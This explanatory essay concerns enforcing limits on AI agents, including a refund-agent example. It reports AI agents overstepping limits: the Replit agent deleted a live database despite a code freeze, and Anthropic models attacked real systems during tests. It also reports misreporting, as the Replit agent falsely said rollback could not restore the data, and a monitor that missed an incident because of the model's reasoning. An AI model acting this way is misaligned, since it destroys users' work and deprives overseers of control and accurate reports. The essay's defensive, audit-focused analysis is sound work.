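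The agent's messages about the deletion were unreliable. *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, from 80 Level, reports that the agent first wrote that something had cleared the data since Lemkin's last session, and later wrote that it had run the command because it had "panicked". It also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function couldn't restore the database, but the rollback worked when Lemkin tried it. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback would undo.

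SaaStr describes this as attempted concealment. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent lacked access to the right internal documents, so its statement about the rollback may have been a wrong guess. The word "panicked" is no better as evidence, because the model generated it only when Lemkin later asked for an explanation. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

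People's accounts can be inexact too. SaaStr writes that Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, but in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), his remark about the eleven warnings follows a complaint that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. The saved conversation would show what the warnings were about. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, the company's snapshots now include the conversation along with the code, files and connected databases.

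### What Replit changed

The agent could delete live data because the app used one database for both development and real use. Developers could separate the two only by hand. Within days, Masad announced automatic separation, better restore functions and a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. A company spokesperson said the agent now "cannot modify production data under any circumstance", according to The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025).

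Replit's current documentation describes a slightly weaker guarantee, under which the agent can still contribute to a loss of live data, but only through a step that a person approves. The agent can read live data only through a read-only copy, but it can change the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column. When the user publishes an update, Replit flags any changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval before making the same changes to the live database. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the new name, the column's data is lost.

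The changes also did not give Lemkin the code freeze he had asked for. On July 20 he posted that nobody could enforce a freeze in such apps, and seconds later the agent broke his latest one. SaaStr accepts that the planning mode would have let him keep asking questions during a freeze, but doubts that it enforces one.

### Stated and enforced limits

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in a prompt. A prompt changes how likely each output is, but it doesn't rule any out. An enforced limit works outside the model, in software that can refuse the model's request. If the agent's database account had been read-only, the database would have rejected the command.

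| Limit | What it prevents | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing for certain | The wording of the prompt |
| Read-only credentials | Changes to data and deletions | Permission settings and rejected commands |
| List of allowed actions | Every action not on the list | The list, its past versions and refused requests |
| Fixed form for tool calls | Requests with missing fields or the wrong kind of value | Each completed field and each rejected form |
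| Spending cap | Payments above a set amount or total | Payments, running totals and blocked attempts |
| Human approval | Any action a person has not yet approved | Who approved what, when, and what they saw |

A log of refused requests is useful to an auditor. If a database rejected 40 delete commands in June, she knows that the permission limit worked and that the model kept trying to delete things. If only an instruction in the prompt limits the agent, she learns much less from a month without deletions, because the model may never have come close to deleting anything. The agent should not be able to edit the log, which needs the same protection against tampering as the rest of the audit trail.

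Each enforced limit also has gaps. Read-only credentials don't stop an agent from copying private data into an email. Credentials can also give more access than their owner realises. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by lifeof_jer, describes a later case in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single request to the hosting provider. When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Separate credentials for the backups would have been more useful than those rules.

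A list of allowed actions is only as strict as its broadest entry. "Look up an order" and "send a reply" are easy to check, but "run a command" could permit almost anything.

Fixed forms can prevent invented details. *System 1 agents* (2026) tested agents with constrained tool calls and found no invented values in 10,888 calls. Some test requests lacked a value the form required, and the agent was supposed to leave that field for the user. When one of these agents filled it in anyway, it used something written elsewhere in the request, so a form could still contain the price of the wrong item. Forms can also make a record inaccurate when no option fits the facts. If a refund form offers only "faulty" and "unwanted" as reasons, the agent has to record a parcel lost in the post as one or the other.

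A cap on each payment doesn't limit the total, because a supplier can split a large invoice into several small ones. The cap also doesn't prevent duplicate payments. If an agent crashes after paying a refund but before sending the receipt, software that saves each completed step can restart at the receipt without paying again. But if the payment went through and its record was lost, the agent's saved history can't prevent a second payment, according to AI Engineer, a conference series for developers. The payment service has to check for duplicates itself, for example by giving each refund a unique key and refusing to use a key twice.

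Human approval counts as an enforced limit only if software blocks the action until the person responds. Lemkin had told the agent to ask permission, but nothing stopped it from going ahead without asking. The approver should also see the exact request the software will carry out, with facts taken from the company's records. If she sees only the agent's summary, she may think she is approving a $40 refund when the request is for $400.

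Most of these controls are much older than AI agents. In TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, an analyst at the research firm Forrester says software development should never rely on AI guardrails alone and recommends the controls professional developers already use.

### Anthropic's open test environment

An enforced limit also has to work as its owners believe it does. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. (The attack during AISI's test in July was a separate case.) The prompts described a simulation with no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that had built the test environments knew that a misconfiguration had left the environments connected to the internet.

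Anthropic reconstructed the incidents afterwards from its transcripts. It began looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and found three cases among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. When it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) a week later, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

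The first search had missed some transcripts. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation group. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, and a Claude model reviewed those and found no other incidents as serious. The records were good enough to reconstruct the incidents, but for months they hadn't prevented anything because nobody had checked them for this problem.

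Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had said they believed. By then, its researchers had rerun one model, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in its transcript with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change the model's actions until it was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it had been reckless in pursuing its task.

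When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the old transcripts, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Another set of monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

The prompts said the environment had no internet access, but didn't tell the models to stay off the internet or specify which systems they were allowed to enter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now recommends phrasing such limits as instructions, checking the isolation before every test, and blocking forbidden actions as they happen. It acknowledges that Anthropic had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

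Instructions can still help when an enforced limit fails. When the researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. In a simulated version of one test, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. A 30% rate would still be far too high for a company with no other protection. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

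An auditor should ask to see a test of each limit, because a network diagram shows only what somebody intended. If an agent is supposed to have no internet access, an engineer can try to reach a harmless outside address from the agent's environment, confirm that the attempt fails, and keep the dated result. The engineer should repeat the test after every change to the set-up.

### Agents built from small models

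Some developers would instead limit the models inside the agent. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA argue that most of an agent's work is narrow and repetitive, such as extracting an order number from an email. A small model, which they define roughly as one with fewer than 10 billion weights, can do many of these jobs at a tenth to a thirtieth of the running cost of a large one. Developers can also train it to use a single output format, so it makes fewer formatting mistakes when it calls a tool.

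Belcak and colleagues suggest that a company convert an existing agent by logging the requests it sends to its large model, sorting them into recurring tasks, and fine-tuning a small model for each task on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The company would keep a large model for open-ended conversation and reasoning. Their argument is mainly about cost and suitability, though they also expect such systems to be faster to debug.

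The approach appeals to auditors because they can test each part alone. If one model only extracts order numbers, an auditor can give it 5,000 labelled emails and count its mistakes. If it starts to fail, the company can replace it without changing the others. The log of requests also shows which part produced a wrong value. Auditors can't test parts or trace errors this way in a single large model that handles the whole job in one go.

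But good parts don't guarantee a good result. Suppose an agent takes twenty steps, each step is right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all twenty are right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so nearly one job in five contains a mistake. Real errors are rarely independent. If the same difficult 1% of cases caused every step to fail, 99% of jobs would be free of mistakes. If no two steps ever failed on the same case, only 80% would be. An auditor who has tested the steps separately can't tell where in that range the agent falls, so she has to test complete jobs as well.

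If errors are independent, each step would have to be right about 99.95% of the time for an agent to get 99% of twenty-step jobs entirely right. A tester would need about 6,000 cases without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that a step fails less than once in 2,000 cases. Some errors will do no harm, and a later step may catch others, but the company has to show this too.

The chance of an error grows with repeated use, as it does with repeated steps. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) tested agents that had to report the official hazard codes for chemicals. On its most pessimistic estimates, the chance of getting every task right fell below one half after 19 tasks for the best single agent and after only 11 for a set-up with several redundant agents, even though extra agents can catch one another's mistakes.

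Faults can also arise between parts that each pass their tests. Suppose a customer paid $108 for a lamp, including 8% tax. One small model reads that price from the order, and a second, which adds tax to every price it receives, passes on a refund of $116.64. Each model did its own task correctly, but their developers had made different assumptions about tax. Only a test that runs from the order to the refund would reveal this.

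The model that plans the work may also be the hardest to replace with a smaller one. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that well-organised small models could match or beat a larger single agent on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. Performance depended mostly on the capacity of the model that divided up the work, and much less on the size of the models that did it. The experiment used only one family of models. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey that strongly favours small models, still reserves large ones for the most challenging cases, including safety-critical judgement. Auditors will probably most want to examine the decisions made in those cases.

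Five specialists also require five sets of training data and five version histories. If the company retrains each one monthly, it will have 60 new versions a year to test, and each round of fine-tuning could have side effects outside the model's task. Splitting the agent into small parts makes it easier to find where a mistake began, but it doesn't limit what the whole agent can do with its credentials.

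### A refund agent with a $200 cap

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer refund requests. The agent reads the customer's email and looks up the purchase in one database table, "orders", with read-only credentials. It can then send a reply or submit a refund form with an order number, an amount and a reason. The payment service rejects any refund above $200, sends money only to the card that paid for the order, and stops all refunds once the day's total reaches $10,000.

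| Subject | Certain from the permissions | Left to the model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | No single refund exceeds $200 | Whether $140 was the right amount |
| Recipient | Money goes only to the card used for the order | Whether the agent chose the right order |
| Data it reads | No table except "orders" | Whether it understood the entry |
| Data it changes | Nothing in the table | What it tells the customer |
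| Total | No more than $10,000 a day | Which customers get the money |

The auditor can establish everything in the middle column without understanding the model. The guarantees would be the same for a tiny model and the most capable one on the market, which fits the OCC's view that an agent's authority matters more than its sophistication.

The auditor has to check that the limits were in force. If refunds are capped at $200, she can submit one for $201 in a test account and see whether the payment service rejects it. She should also look at the history of the settings, in case someone raised the cap to $2,000 for a week in November, and ask whether the agent has any other credentials. If the cap is enforced only in the prompt, or in code that the agent can edit, she can't be certain that it was in force.

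The two caps still allow a customer to recover $380 on one order in two payments of $190. The shop could prevent this by capping total refunds per order at $200. Capping them at what the customer paid would also have stopped the $116.64 refund for the $108 lamp. Each of these rules uses permissions to enforce a limit that would otherwise depend on the model's judgement.

Many decisions will remain that no rule can settle. Suppose the agent pays 3,000 refunds a month, averaging $60, and 3% of them are wrong. The shop loses $5,400 a month on 90 refunds, all within the limits. An auditor who reads a random sample of 200 refunds can expect to find about six wrong ones. The sample should also include requests that the agent turned down, because an agent could refuse every customer whose English is poor without ever exceeding a spending cap.

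### The cost of tight limits

Tighter limits could reduce the shop's losses, but they would also make the agent less useful. An agent that can read only the "orders" table can't see the courier's report that a parcel never arrived, so it may refuse a valid request or pay out for a parcel that a neighbour signed for. Read-only access to the delivery records would probably improve its decisions, but it would also expose more customer data and give the auditor one more permission to check.

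The shop could also lower the cap to $25 and send larger refunds to an employee for approval. If 2,400 of the month's 3,000 refunds need approval and each takes two minutes, the work would take 80 hours, about half of a full-time job. The employee would approve about 97 of every 100 requests, and would soon do it without reading them. The record would still show a named person approving each refund, making the control look stronger than it was.

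Trained staff make similar mistakes. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so the faults stayed in place longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. The shop might do better to require the employee's approval only when a refund is large, the customer has already had several, or the amount doesn't match the order. The employee would then get perhaps ten requests a day and have time to read them.

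Some limits have few drawbacks. A separate development database lets Replit's agent work freely on data that nobody needs, whereas planning mode makes the agent safe by stopping it from building anything. Refunds have no development copy, since the money is either paid or not. But the shop could hold refunds above $100 for a day before paying them, while software looks for duplicates and staff check a few by hand. Customers would wait slightly longer, but the shop could still cancel mistakes that nobody noticed when the agent made them.
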